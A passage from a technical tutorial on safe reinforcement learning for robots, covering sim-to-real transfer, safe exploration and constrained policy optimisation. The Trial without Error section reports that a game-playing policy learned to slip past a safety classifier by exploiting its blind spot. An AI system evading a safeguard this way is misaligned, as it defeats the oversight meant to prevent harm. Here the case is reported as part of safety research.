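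Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, studied robots that had to find the place shown in a photograph. During training, the simulator let the robot slide along obstacles, and the reward did not penalize contact. The trained policy succeeded in 83.6% of simulated episodes with sliding on but only 54.6% with it off, mostly because it got stuck against obstacles.

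The same network did even worse when it trained without sliding from the start, with a success rate of 31.7%. It got stuck so often that it rarely reached the goal and had little chance to learn what a goal looked like. When the policy that had learned with sliding trained for another 100 million steps without it, its success rate rose to 65.7%. An unrealistic simulator can therefore help early in training, as long as the policy later trains under realistic rules. The exception was a larger network already trained to compare images, which did slightly better with realistic collisions throughout.

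### Braking too late

A policy can also fail because the robot itself behaves differently than it did in training. Suppose the policy has learned to brake from 2 m/s when the robot is 1.1 m from a wall. At a deceleration of 2 m/s², the robot stops 10 cm short of the wall. On a dusty floor that allows only 1.5 m/s², it needs 1.33 m to stop and hits the wall at 0.84 m/s. If the deceleration is still 2 m/s² but the brakes respond 0.1 seconds later than expected, the robot travels 0.2 m before it starts to slow and hits the wall at 0.63 m/s. By the time the problem shows up in its speed readings, the robot has already left the viability kernel.

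The standard remedy is domain randomisation, which means randomly varying the simulator's properties during training. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) measured its benefits and drawbacks with racing drones. They estimated a small drone's properties, such as its thrust and how fast its motors respond, from manual flights, then multiplied each property by a random factor within a set range during training. Each policy then made three real 12-second flights around a seven-gate track.

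| Range of variation | Gates passed in simulation | Gates passed in reality | Average real speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 5–7 | 6.5–6.6 |
| ±10% | 46 | 38–39 | 7.1 |
| ±20% | 43 | 35–36 | 6.5–6.6 |
| ±30% | 41 | 37 | 6.3–6.4 |
| Wide enough for two drone sizes | 42 | 31 | 6.3–6.4 |

The policy trained without randomisation flew as well as any other in simulation but failed almost immediately in reality. A randomisation range of 10% solved most of the problem, and wider ranges slowed the drone. The track had no obstacles apart from the gates, so the results measure control of the drone, not obstacle avoidance as such.

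The drone flies more slowly because the policy must choose actions that work for every version of the drone, without information about which one it is flying. If the braking robot's deceleration could be anywhere between 1.4 and 2.6 m/s², the robot would have to start braking 1.43 m from the wall to guarantee that it stops in time, even on floors where 0.77 m would be enough.

Randomisation also protects only against differences within the chosen range. In simulation, policies for the small drone crashed in at least 99.8% of runs on a larger one, even after training with 30% variation. Some errors involve effects the designer never thought to vary. The drone in *SIGN* (2025), for example, drifted slightly sideways when it turned on the spot, which raised the risk of hitting something beside it.

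### Small errors in the sensor readings

Even when every obstacle is visible and familiar, small errors in the readings can add up. Suppose a robot's speed command is a weighted sum of 1,200 LiDAR distances, with weights of size 0.05, so that a 1 cm error in one reading changes the speed by 0.0005 m/s. If the errors are random and independent, they mostly cancel, and the total change is typically about 0.02 m/s, but if they all push the speed in the same direction, it is 0.6 m/s. A real network is more complicated, but it responds to small changes in roughly this way. Errors with a common cause, such as a tilted sensor, are the most worrying because they may not cancel.

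Small errors matter most where the best action changes abruptly. When a pillar is straight ahead, turning left and turning right may be equally good, so a tiny change in the sensor readings can switch the policy from one to the other. If the policy switches at every step, the robot keeps driving at the pillar.

Kadian and colleagues found a sign of this sensitivity when they removed 5% of the triangles that made up the surfaces in their simulated room, and the correlation between simulated and real results fell by 23%. But the experiment measured how well the simulator predicted performance, not how often small errors led to collisions.

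The obvious precaution is to add realistic noise during training. Yang and colleagues trained the part of their network that processes depth images on a large set of synthetic images containing errors like those of a real stereo camera. The complete policy then steered a robot with wheeled legs through various real environments without further training.

### Why near-collisions get the least practice

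These differences are most harmful close to obstacles, where a good policy has little recent experience. Early in training, a policy often moves fast towards a wall with barely enough room to stop, but a skilled policy slows down earlier and is rarely in that state. If one step in 10,000 comes from such states, they make up only about 26 of the 262,000 steps in each RoboMaster update. The same weights determine the policy's actions everywhere, so training on the other steps can change how it responds to an imminent collision, with hardly any data to correct the change.

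Rare failures also reduce the average return only slightly. As with the mouse and the cheese, a policy that fails in one training episode out of 1,000 loses at most 0.1% of the possible range of returns. Training may well stop before it removes an error that small.

Distribution shift then takes the robot into these states more often. Suppose that in simulation a robot comes dangerously close to an obstacle in 0.1% of steps, and each such step has a 5% chance of leading to a collision. At ten steps a second, it collides about once every 33 minutes. If slower brakes make close approaches ten times as common, it collides about once every three minutes, even if it responds to each one as well as before. Designers can give the policy more practice by starting some training episodes in near-collision states, but this uses training time on situations that it would rarely meet.

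### Slowing down when uncertain

A robot could also detect an unfamiliar situation and slow down. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues developed an early version of this idea in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017). Their robot predicts the probability of collision for many possible command sequences and follows the sequence with the lowest overall penalty.

The predictions come from several neural networks, each of which learns from a different random sample of the robot's experience. They tend to agree in familiar situations and disagree in unfamiliar ones. If f is a network's raw output, the cautious estimate of the collision probability is

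P = L(mean of f + u × standard deviation of f), where L(y) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ)

The number u sets how cautious the robot is. The expected penalty for a collision is the product of P, the square of the speed, and a fixed weight.

For example, if u is 1 and the mean output is −4, the mean alone gives a collision probability of 1.8%. The estimate rises only to 2.9% if the networks nearly agree, with a standard deviation of 0.5, but to 27% if they disagree, with a standard deviation of 3. The robot would then have to drive at about a third of the speed to keep the expected collision cost the same.

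Kahn and colleagues tested the method on a model car that learned to avoid obstacles from camera images. During training, the car had 13% fewer crashes at speeds above 0.6 m/s than it did with a version of the method that ignored uncertainty. This result comes from only two training runs per version. The final controllers performed about equally well, with almost 70% of drives free of collisions. A real drone also crashed less during training but took longer to approach its target speed.

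In simulation, the researchers replaced the uncertainty estimate with a constant to check whether the benefit came from general caution. Small constants made the drone no safer, and a large one made it safer but much slower. The uncertainty estimates were therefore useful, but Kahn and colleagues warn that the method depends on how good they are. If the estimates are too low, the robot may crash at high speed, and if they are too high, it remains overly cautious permanently. The method is also unlikely to help with glass, because a sensor reading taken through a window can look just like familiar open space, and the networks may all predict that the way is clear.

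### Transfer in 2025 and 2026

Recent policies often work on real machines without further training, but their success still depends heavily on the surroundings. *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a drone with an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of complete images. The drone had to reach a goal 5 to 10 m away without touching anything. It succeeded in 5 of 5, 5 of 6 and 4 of 6 flights in three arenas. It did best where most obstacles were poles and worse among plants, screens and block towers. Both crashes in the densest arena happened in cluttered pockets, where the policy had also tended to fail in simulation.

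Tests this small can succeed by luck. A drone that succeeds on only 55% of flights has a 5% chance of completing five out of five. Simulated tests can be larger, but they may miss the differences that cause failures in reality. *SIGN*'s policy, for instance, reached its goal in 96.7% of trials among poles when the researchers moved it from one simulator to another with more realistic flight dynamics.

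For cars, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, trained a policy in a simulator that draws vehicles and pedestrians as plain boxes. They used reinforcement learning to train a teacher policy that knew every road user's exact position, then trained a second policy to imitate it from images of the boxes. They then adapted only the second policy's image-processing part to real camera data. In a photorealistic simulator, the car completed on average 78.6% of the route in easy scenarios, 60.7% in medium ones, 32.7% in hard ones and 35.4% in extreme ones. A policy with a similar design that had learned from human driving did about as well overall, and its route completion also fell, from 80.9% in easy scenarios to 33.8% in hard ones.

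## Avoiding collisions during learning

A robot that keeps learning after it leaves the simulator can adapt to slower brakes, dusty floors and unfamiliar obstacles. But a robot that learns by trial and error must collide with things to learn which actions cause collisions. Safe exploration methods cannot prevent these collisions without prior knowledge, so they all rely on something the designer provides in advance, such as a simulator, a human supervisor or a safe starting policy.

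### Why prior knowledge is necessary

Suppose a robot has a wall in front of it, open floor behind it and two commands, A and B. One command drives it forwards and the other backwards, but the robot can't tell which is which until it tries one. Either command could drive it into the wall, so no learning method can guarantee that the first move is safe. Refusing to move isn't always safe either, because a drone that switches off its motors falls.

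Experience prevents collisions only if it carries over to actions the robot hasn't tried. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, point out that safe learning is impossible without further assumptions, because in a system with sudden jumps even a slight change of policy can drastically change behaviour. They therefore assume a limit on how quickly outcomes change, and an initial policy that is safe in at least a small region. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) also requires safe initial policies, which could come from a simulator or recorded demonstrations.

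Without such knowledge, the realistic aim is to reduce collisions rather than eliminate them. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) start training with a strict limit on the total safety cost per episode and loosen it step by step. They raise the limit when the measured cost is well below it and lower it when the cost is well above it. The policy also receives how much of the limit remains as an input. This improved safety during training in simulation, but they expect that a robot learning without a model of its environment will almost certainly enter unsafe regions at some point.

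### Crashing in simulation first

The simplest precaution is to train the robot in simulation, as with the RoboMaster. This prevents physical collisions during the simulated part of training, but it doesn't guarantee that the real robot will avoid them, because the simulator may be inaccurate.

*SLAC* (2025) uses simulation to prepare a robot for learning in the real world. In the simulator, the robot learns a compact set of actions that it can use for many tasks. The reward encourages varied behaviour but penalizes large or abruptly changing commands, collisions and excessive force. When the real robot later learns a task by trying out these actions, even its random attempts should be fairly gentle, although the penalties only make dangerous movements less likely and don't rule them out. The same penalties worked for all the real tasks, so the designers didn't have to write new ones.

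*SafeDojo* (2026) replaces the hand-built simulator with a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next. The policy learns from rewards and costs in these predicted runs. On real Franka arms, it completed an average of 76% of trials across five tasks, and 70% without violating safety. These figures come from a modest number of trials and describe the trained policy rather than the learning period, when mistakes happened only in the model's predictions.

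### A human who blocks dangerous actions

Some dangers are hard to simulate, especially those involving people. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a human supervisor watched the learner and blocked dangerous actions before they took effect. The experiments used three Atari games, each with one outcome that the learner was never supposed to cause.

For the first 4.5 hours, the game ran slowly enough for the supervisor to check every frame. If the policy chose a dangerous action, the supervisor replaced it with a safe one and the policy received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network classifier to imitate these decisions and set it to block too many actions rather than too few. The classifier took over from the supervisor, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

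| Game | Forbidden outcome | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | Never happened |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own barriers | Never happened |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 0.0001 per frame |

Without any supervision, the forbidden outcome occurred more than 10,000 times in each game. In Road Runner, it occurred at a rate of 0.005 per frame, 50 times the rate with blocking.

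Saunders and colleagues also tested a policy that received large penalties for forbidden actions but could still take them. It caused far fewer forbidden outcomes than the unsupervised policy, but it never stopped causing them. In Pong, this happened because of catastrophic forgetting. Once the policy rarely entered the forbidden zone, further training weakened what it had learned about the penalty. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a forbidden action varied between one in a billion and 30%.

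To check this explanation, they froze the network's weights and counted how often the policy attempted a forbidden action. The average fell from 0.012 to 0.003 per game, and to zero when they also removed the randomness from the policy's choices. Removing only the randomness didn't help. A robot that keeps learning could forget how to avoid a wall in the same way, so a safeguard has to stay in place even after the robot appears to have learned to avoid it.

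The classifier can also fail. In Road Runner, a player who dies at the right moment repeats the first level and can earn more points than on the second. An early classifier blocked the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the policy learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner, where the classifier did not recognise the danger. Deaths rose almost to the unsupervised rate. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels, and the retrained classifier cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

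#### How much supervision it takes

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time required as

time = seconds per observation × observations per dangerous one × dangerous examples needed

In Pong, human supervision took 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about four and a half hours. The supervisor saw a dangerous action once in 166 observations because the untrained policy attempted them often. Once the policy had learned to avoid them, the rate fell to about one in 100,000, at which collecting 120 examples would take 110 days. It is therefore much harder to train a classifier for the remaining dangers when the policy is already fairly safe. The paper suggests having the learner seek out dangerous situations early, while a human is there to block dangerous actions.

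The method has no formal guarantee. It prevents every collision only if the supervisor recognises every dangerous action in time and the classifier makes no mistakes afterwards. The games also made the supervisor's task easier, because a last-moment correction could always prevent the forbidden outcome. A robot at 2 m/s travels 1.6 m in the 0.8 seconds that each observation took in Pong, and it needs another metre to stop if it brakes at 2 m/s². The supervisor would have to intervene before the robot left the viability kernel, well before a collision looked imminent.

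#### Intervention on real robots

Human intervention has since become a common part of learning on real robots. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several earlier systems. One, RLIF, gives the robot a negative reward when a person takes over, so the robot can learn from the interruption even if the person's correction is poor. Another, HIL-SERL, stores the corrections both with its demonstrations and with the robot's own experience. In general, these systems still need someone to watch the robot, decide when to take over and show it what to do.

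*UniIntervene++* gives these jobs to a second learned agent, which also decides when to return control to the policy. This agent learns at the same time as the policy, so it can make mistakes too, and a human still has to be available to catch them.

*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses fixed geometric rules instead of a supervisor to keep a robot safe. When the robot stops making progress, it replays part of a successful demonstration. The geometric rules need no training examples, but they can protect only against dangers the designer has described.

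### Growing a safe set

If a robot already has some safe behaviour, it can try small variations and use the results to judge what else is safe. The set of actions it is allowed to try then grows outwards from those it started with.

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall and brakes at a fixed mark. From 1.0 m/s, it stops with 0.6 m of clearance. The designer knows that each extra metre per second reduces the clearance by at most 0.5 m. At speed v, the clearance is therefore at least

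0.6 − 0.5 × (v − 1.0)

This guaranteed margin reaches zero at 2.2 m/s, so every lower speed is safe, although the robot has tested only one. It can now try 2.0 m/s, where the rule guarantees that it will stop with at least 0.1 m to spare. If it stops with 0.3 m to spare, the same calculation raises the limit to 2.0 + 0.3/0.5 = 2.6 m/s.

The guarantee holds only if the figure of 0.5, called a Lipschitz constant, is large enough. Suppose the brakes provide only 2 m/s². The robot needs 0.25 m to stop from 1.0 m/s, so the mark must be 0.85 m from the wall. Close to 1.0 m/s, the clearance shrinks by about 0.5 m for each extra metre per second. But stopping distance grows with the square of speed. From 2.0 m/s the robot needs 1 m to stop, so it hits the wall at 0.77 m/s in a test that the rule allowed. A constant of 1.1 would have been large enough for speeds up to 2.2 m/s, but after the first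 test the rule would have allowed only speeds below about 1.5 m/s.

#### Using a model that estimates its own error

A Gaussian process, a statistical model, can make fuller use of the measurements by giving a prediction and a standard deviation for each untried action. The standard deviation is usually larger further from the data. The robot treats an action as safe only if the prediction minus a multiple of the standard deviation is acceptable. For example, if the model predicts 0.35 m of clearance at 1.8 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, subtracting two standard deviations leaves 0.15 m, and the robot may try it. A prediction of 0.2 m with a standard deviation of 0.15 m fails because the result is −0.1 m, but the action may pass once nearby measurements have reduced the uncertainty.

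Berkenkamp and colleagues extend this idea to whole policies. They use a Lyapunov function W(x), which is zero at a target state and positive everywhere else, rather like energy. If the policy lowers W at every step throughout the region where W is below some level, a robot that starts in that region never leaves it and eventually settles at the target.

Their algorithm first finds the largest region in which W must fall, even when the model's predictions are as wrong as its uncertainty allows. It then picks the action with the most uncertain result from those that would keep the robot inside the region despite that uncertainty. Observing the result improves the model, so the next region can be larger. The robot stays inside the safe region throughout training with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the initial policy is safe, the system changes smoothly and the uncertainty estimates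 are correct.

They tested a practical version on a simulated pendulum with a motor too weak to recover from a large lean. The starting model gave the pendulum too little mass and ignored friction. After 50 measurements, the safe region had grown considerably and the pendulum had never fallen. They compared performance only with the initial controller's, so the test doesn't show how often an ordinary learner would have let the pendulum fall.

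The method is hard to scale because it checks the condition on a grid of states. With 100 values for each variable, the two variables of a pendulum give 10,000 grid points, but six variables give a trillion.

#### ActSafe

ActSafe, an algorithm by As and colleagues, avoids this grid. It learns a model of how the robot moves and considers every version of that model that fits the data. A policy counts as safe if its expected total cost stays within the limit under all of these versions. Suppose the limit is 0.05 collisions per episode and three versions remain, which predict 0.01, 0.02 and 0.08 for a new policy. The robot may not use that policy until more data rule out the third version.

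Training has two phases. In the first, the robot ignores the task and tries the safe policies whose results are most uncertain, to expand its set of safe policies. In the second, it maximises reward within that set. A proof by As and colleagues shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost is within the limit in every episode. The proof assumes smooth dynamics, an initial set of safe policies and reliable uncertainty estimates. The guarantee limits only the average cost, so it allows occasional collisions unless the limit is zero.

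In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, ActSafe with a Gaussian process incurred no safety penalties over ten episodes of exploration. A version that relied on the model's average prediction did incur penalties, as did an earlier exploration method with no safety constraint.

Gaussian processes are impractical for camera images, so for visual tasks As and colleagues used a group of neural networks and measured uncertainty by how much they disagreed. They tested this version on OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks in which robots drive through clutter and receive a penalty when they hit it. ActSafe violated the limit much less than the other methods tested, and its reward was slightly lower than the best of theirs. However, every method was first trained for 200,000 steps without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. Those steps were under 5% of all the data, but a physical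 robot could collide many times during them.

### Handing over to a recovery policy

A robot can also learn to predict danger and switch to a different policy in time. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train a task policy to collect reward and a recovery policy to reduce the risk of collision. A third network, the safety critic, estimates that risk:

risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ_risk × (average risk at the next step)

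Here c is 1 if the robot is in collision and 0 otherwise, and γ_risk is a separate discount factor. When the task policy outputs an action whose risk is above a set threshold, the robot takes the recovery policy's action instead.

The discount factor determines how early this happens. An action that makes a collision inevitable k steps later has a risk of γ_risk to the power k. On a real robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.05. Since 0.55⁵ is just above 0.05, the critic can detect an inevitable collision up to five steps ahead. This would be too late for the robot that brakes from 2 m/s, because its collisions can become unavoidable ten steps in advance, when the risk is only 0.0025. Raising the discount factor gives an earlier warning, but if it is too high, the estimated risk spreads over so many states that the critic can hardly tell safe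 states from unsafe ones.

The task policy also has to learn from steps on which the recovery policy took over. The algorithm records the outcome as if the task policy's proposed action had caused it, so the task policy learns what happens when it proposes a dangerous action. Without this relabeling, the robot rarely completed its task.

#### Results on a surgical robot

The real robot was a da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate, cable-driven arms. It had to move the tip of one arm to within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles, guided by images from an overhead camera. The researchers ran each algorithm three times and calculated

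(successes + 1) / (collisions + 1)

Recovery RL's ratio was about three times that of the next best method, which adjusted a penalty weight during training. In six simulated tasks, the advantage ranged from two to 20 times.

The ratio leaves out the collisions the critic needed for its initial training. The researchers recorded 6,000 steps while deliberately steering the arm towards obstacles, and 649 of those steps were in collision. The movements were controlled, and the rival method's critic used the same data, but the robot still learned about collisions by having them. On a simulated task, Recovery RL did much worse without this initial training, although 1,000 recorded steps were enough.

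Recovery RL has no formal safety guarantee, because the critic may miss a danger and the recovery policy may fail to escape it. In the simulated maze and in a task where a gripper had to pull out a block, the recovery policy was already in control for at least 83% of the violations. On the real robot, it was never in control when a collision happened, so those failures came from the critic missing the danger.

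*SafeExplorer* (2026) uses a similar arrangement to reduce falls while simulated robots, including a four-legged one, learn to move. It still depends on a hand-defined safe region and a recovery controller that can fail. The paper leaves tests on physical robots to future work and says the method does not replace emergency stops or human supervision.

### Stopping when no action is safe

An emergency stop can be part of the learning method itself. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced an algorithm called MASE, which estimates the cost μ of each action and a bound Γ on the error of that estimate. The robot may take an action only if

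μ + Γ ≤ b

where b is the most cost it may incur at that step. If b is 0.2, an action with an estimated cost of 0.1 is allowed when the error bound is 0.05 but not when it is 0.15. If no action passes, the robot makes an emergency stop and the episode ends.

The algorithm then penalizes the action that led to this situation. The penalty is a constant K divided by the smallest error bound among the available actions. With K = 1, a bound of 0.5 gives a penalty of 2, and a bound of 0.05 gives 20. Early in training, many stops are unnecessary because the estimates are poor, so the penalties are small. As the estimates improve, the algorithm recalculates the penalties in its stored data.

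MASE guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that no training step exceeds its safety-cost limit. The guarantee requires error bounds that hold everywhere and an emergency stop that is always available and returns the robot to a safe starting state. The second condition is hard to meet for a moving machine, because an emergency stop comes too late once the robot has left the viability kernel. The safety cost would have to exceed the limit in those states as well as on contact.

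Wachi and colleagues tested MASE on two *Safety Gym* tasks with a limit of 20 unsafe steps per episode. MASE stayed within this limit in every episode. An algorithm without safety constraints exceeded it repeatedly, as did two standard constrained methods, including constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which the next section explains. A fourth method, designed to satisfy the limit in every episode, exceeded it in some. MASE may still have made contact with obstacles, since an episode with 20 unsafe steps counted as safe. All the experiments were in simulation.

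### Counting violations during training

A test of the finished policy doesn't count collisions that happened during training. OpenAI therefore recommended also reporting the average cost over all of training, which is the total cost divided by the number of steps. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, this average is the fraction of steps that were unsafe.

The total number of collisions during training matters too, because some methods need far more steps than others. A robot that collides on one step in 10,000 has 1,000 collisions over ten million steps, while one that collides ten times as often but needs only 100,000 steps has 100. The total should include collisions during any warm-up period and any staged to collect data.

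Recovery RL's ratio combines safety with success, so robots with very different numbers of collisions can get similar scores. A robot with 300 successes and nine collisions scores 30.1, while one with 30 successes and no collisions scores 31.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that it also matters whether unsafe steps come singly or in long runs, because one long violation may do more harm than several brief ones with the same total cost. For each episode, their measure takes

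longest run of consecutive unsafe steps / length of the episode

The measure takes the highest value from each batch of episodes, then averages those values over the worst batches. It is calculated separately for the beginning, middle and end of training.

In one test, a simulated agent had to get as close as possible to the centre of a circular zone without entering it. Each episode lasted up to 50 steps, and the limit on total cost was 5. The table compares CPO with WCSAC, which limits the mean cost of the worst episodes, and TRPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a penalty weight.

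| Algorithm | Unsafe steps during training | Longest-run measure, last third of training | Cost per episode after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 11% | 0.20 | 8.28 |
| WCSAC | 11% | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 21% | 0.19 | 9.00 |

WCSAC had the safest final policy, but in its worst episodes late in training, the agent stayed in the forbidden zone continuously for about half the episode. CPO had the same share of unsafe steps, but in much shorter stretches. The true difference in stretch length may be even larger, because CPO's figure reflects the worst of ten episodes per batch, while WCSAC's batches contained only one.

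The new measure isn't enough by itself. For example, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest value because its agent had settled on a short path straight through the zone, which broke the cost limit every time. The measure also reveals little about crashes that end an episode, since the run then lasts only one step however hard the impact was. The number of collisions and the speed of each would be more informative for such crashes.

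### The route a cautious robot never tries

Caution during learning can lower the quality of the final policy. MASE ended with less reward than the less safe methods. Wachi and colleagues attribute this to overcautious error bounds and emergency stops that cut exploration short. ActSafe also finished with a lower reward on the pendulum than the versions that broke the constraint.

The robot may miss a better policy even when that policy is safe. Suppose a robot crosses a hall along a lane it knows is safe, with a return of 4. A lane 1 m to the left has a return of 3, and one 3 m to the left has a return of 7. At first, the robot has only enough data to certify lanes up to 1 m away. If it always takes the certified lane with the highest return, it stays where it is, gathers no data near the edge of the safe set and never certifies the best lane.

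A robot that deliberately explores the edge gives up about 1 unit of return per trip, but it may gradually collect enough measurements to certify lanes 2 m and then 3 m away. If this takes ten trips, the robot loses about 10 units, which it can recover in four trips on the best lane. ActSafe explores this way in its first phase. In three simulated tasks that gave a reward only at the goal, ActSafe did far better than a version that pursued reward from the start, and it broke the cost limit only once.

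Deliberate exploration still can't reach safe policies that are separated from the known safe set by unsafe ones. If shelves block every lane about 2 m to the left, the robot cannot certify the lane beyond them by small safe steps, however long it explores. ActSafe guarantees a nearly optimal policy only among those that the safe set can reach from its starting point. To learn that the far lane is safe, the robot needs outside information. For example, a person could drive it along that lane once, which would give the safe set a second place to grow from.

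## Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation needs only a cost signal and a limit, unlike the cautious methods of the previous section, which need prior knowledge such as a safe starting policy or reliable error bounds. The robot may collide while it learns, and the algorithm adjusts the policy until the average cost falls to the limit.

### From a limit to a moving weight

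Let J(π) be a policy's average return and J_C(π) its average total cost per episode. The CMDP problem is then

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where d is the limit. The usual way to solve it is to combine both quantities in a single expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Suppose that the limit is 25 and that a policy has a return of 10 and a cost of 40. Its Lagrangian is 10 − 15λ, which falls without bound as λ grows. If the policy's cost were 20, the Lagrangian would be 10 + 5λ, and its smallest value would be 10, at λ = 0. The smallest value over all λ is therefore the return itself for a policy within the limit and minus infinity for any other. This makes the constrained problem equivalent to

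max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ)

Algorithms approach the solution by alternating between the two variables. While λ is fixed, λd is a constant, so improving the policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc. While the policy is fixed, lowering L means raising λ if the cost is above the limit and reducing it if the cost is below. Each round of training has three steps:

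1. Run the current policy and record the reward and cost of every step.
2. Improve the policy on reward minus λ times cost.
3. Set λ to max(0, λ + η(measured cost − limit)).

With a limit of 25, a measured cost of 40 and a step size η of 0.05, the weight λ rises by 0.05 × 15 = 0.75. If the next measured cost is 15, λ falls by 0.5. The designer chooses the limit and the algorithm searches for the weight, so the designer doesn't have to guess a suitable fixed penalty, which may not exist.

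Any policy-gradient method can carry out the second step. PPO-Lagrangian uses PPO, and TRPO-Lagrangian uses the older trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far each update may change the policy. A large λ can make these updates too big, so Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, divide the combined objective by 1 + λ. At λ = 4, reward has a weight of 0.2 and cost 0.8. They also train separate value functions for reward and cost, because a single value function for r − λc would become outdated every time λ changed.

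### Why the cost overshoots

The rule for λ responds to violations only gradually. As long as λ stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all past differences between cost and limit. Control engineers call this integral control, and it tends to oscillate.

A simplified model shows why. Suppose that pursuing reward raises the cost by 5 each round and the penalty lowers it by 5λ, so the cost holds steady when λ is 1. Training starts with the cost at its limit of 25 and λ at 0, and η is 0.05. The cost climbs to 35 by the third round because λ has had little time to grow. The cost then falls, but λ keeps rising while the cost is above 25. By the sixth round, the cost has almost returned to the limit, but λ is 2, twice the value that would hold the cost steady. The cost therefore drops to 15 before λ has shrunk enough for it to rise again, and the cycle repeats.

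In this model, λ peaks three rounds, or a quarter of a cycle, after the cost does. Stooke and colleagues observed the same quarter-cycle lag in real training runs. They found oscillations, or overshoot that was slow to settle, in most of the *Safety Gym* tasks they tried.

A robot can also learn something new that makes the current λ too small. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone. With a Lagrangian method, the robot roughly kept to the limit until about the 350th round, when it learned to run. Constraint violations then spiked because the robot's ability to earn reward by leaving the zone had improved faster than λ could rise.

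Starting with a very large λ avoids early violations. However, when Achiam and colleagues tried an initial value of 1,000 in two tasks with a simpler robot, the policy satisfied the constraint but could earn much less reward.

Researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions, Lagrangian methods converge to the best policy within the constraint limit. However, Stooke and colleagues point out that the proofs require λ to change more slowly than the policy, which allows many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

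### Damping the oscillation

Stooke and colleagues replaced the update with PID control, a standard technique in engineering. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, the three terms that now make up λ:

λ = max(0, K_P(J_C − d) + K_I·S + K_D·D)

S is the running total of J_C − d, and the algorithm keeps this total from falling below zero. D is the increase in cost since the last measurement, or zero if the cost fell. The constants K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each term. When K_P and K_D are zero, the rule is the ordinary one.

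The proportional term responds immediately to a violation and falls to zero when the violation ends. The table shows its effect in the simplified model, with K_I set to 0.05 in both cases.

| Round | Cost, K_P = 0 | λ | Cost, K_P = 0.1 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 0 | 25.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 35.3 | 1.20 | 30.3 | 1.36 |
| 6 | 26.1 | 2.02 | 25.4 | 1.15 |
| 9 | 14.8 | 0.91 | 24.4 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 22.8 | 0 | 24.9 | 0.98 |

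With the proportional term, the cost peaks at 31.3 and then settles near the limit. The integral term is still needed to hold λ at 1 when the cost is exactly 25, because the proportional term is then zero.

The derivative term can act before the cost exceeds its limit. If the limit is 25 and the cost rises from 15 to 20, a K_D of 0.2 adds 1 to λ. In one of Stooke and colleagues' tests, the derivative term removed the overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit, which would give a human supervisor more time to intervene.

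In four tasks, with four runs for each setting, the proportional term reduced the cost above the limit, summed over training, for a wide range of K_I values. A large K_I could also suppress the oscillations without the proportional term, but the policy then earned less reward because noise in the measured cost made λ jump between extremes.

Designers also have to account for the scale of the reward. If all rewards are ten times larger, λ has to be ten times larger to balance them, and with the same constants it takes much longer to reach that value. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescale the cost's influence at each update so that, at λ = 1, reward and cost affect the network's weights equally. With this change, training in one task was almost identical whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

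Later tests of PID control have had mixed results. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID control and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. In one task with a simulated car, the average cost per episode during training was 13.7 with PID control and 16.7 without it, but the worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83 with it and 64 without it.

### How CPO chooses each update

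Achiam and colleagues' constrained policy optimisation (CPO) calculates the weight λ from scratch at every update instead of carrying it over from the previous round. To do this, it must predict how a change of policy will affect the cost before the robot has tried the new policy.

The starting point is an exact formula for the difference between a new policy π′ and the current policy π:

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × average of A_C(s, a)

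In this formula, J_C is the discounted cost and A_C is the cost advantage, which is the advantage calculated from costs instead of rewards. The average is over the states the new policy visits and the actions it takes there. The algorithm has no data from those states because the robot has only run the current policy.

CPO therefore uses the states it has already recorded instead. It can account for the new policy's choice of actions by reweighting the data. For example, if an action had a probability of 0.2 under the current policy and has 0.3 under the new one, it counts 1.5 times. The resulting estimate, called a surrogate, is accurate for small policy changes but unreliable for large ones because it ignores where the new actions lead. If a new policy makes the robot drive slightly faster, each command may look only a little riskier in the recorded states, but the robot will reach the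 next wall at a speed that the data don't cover.

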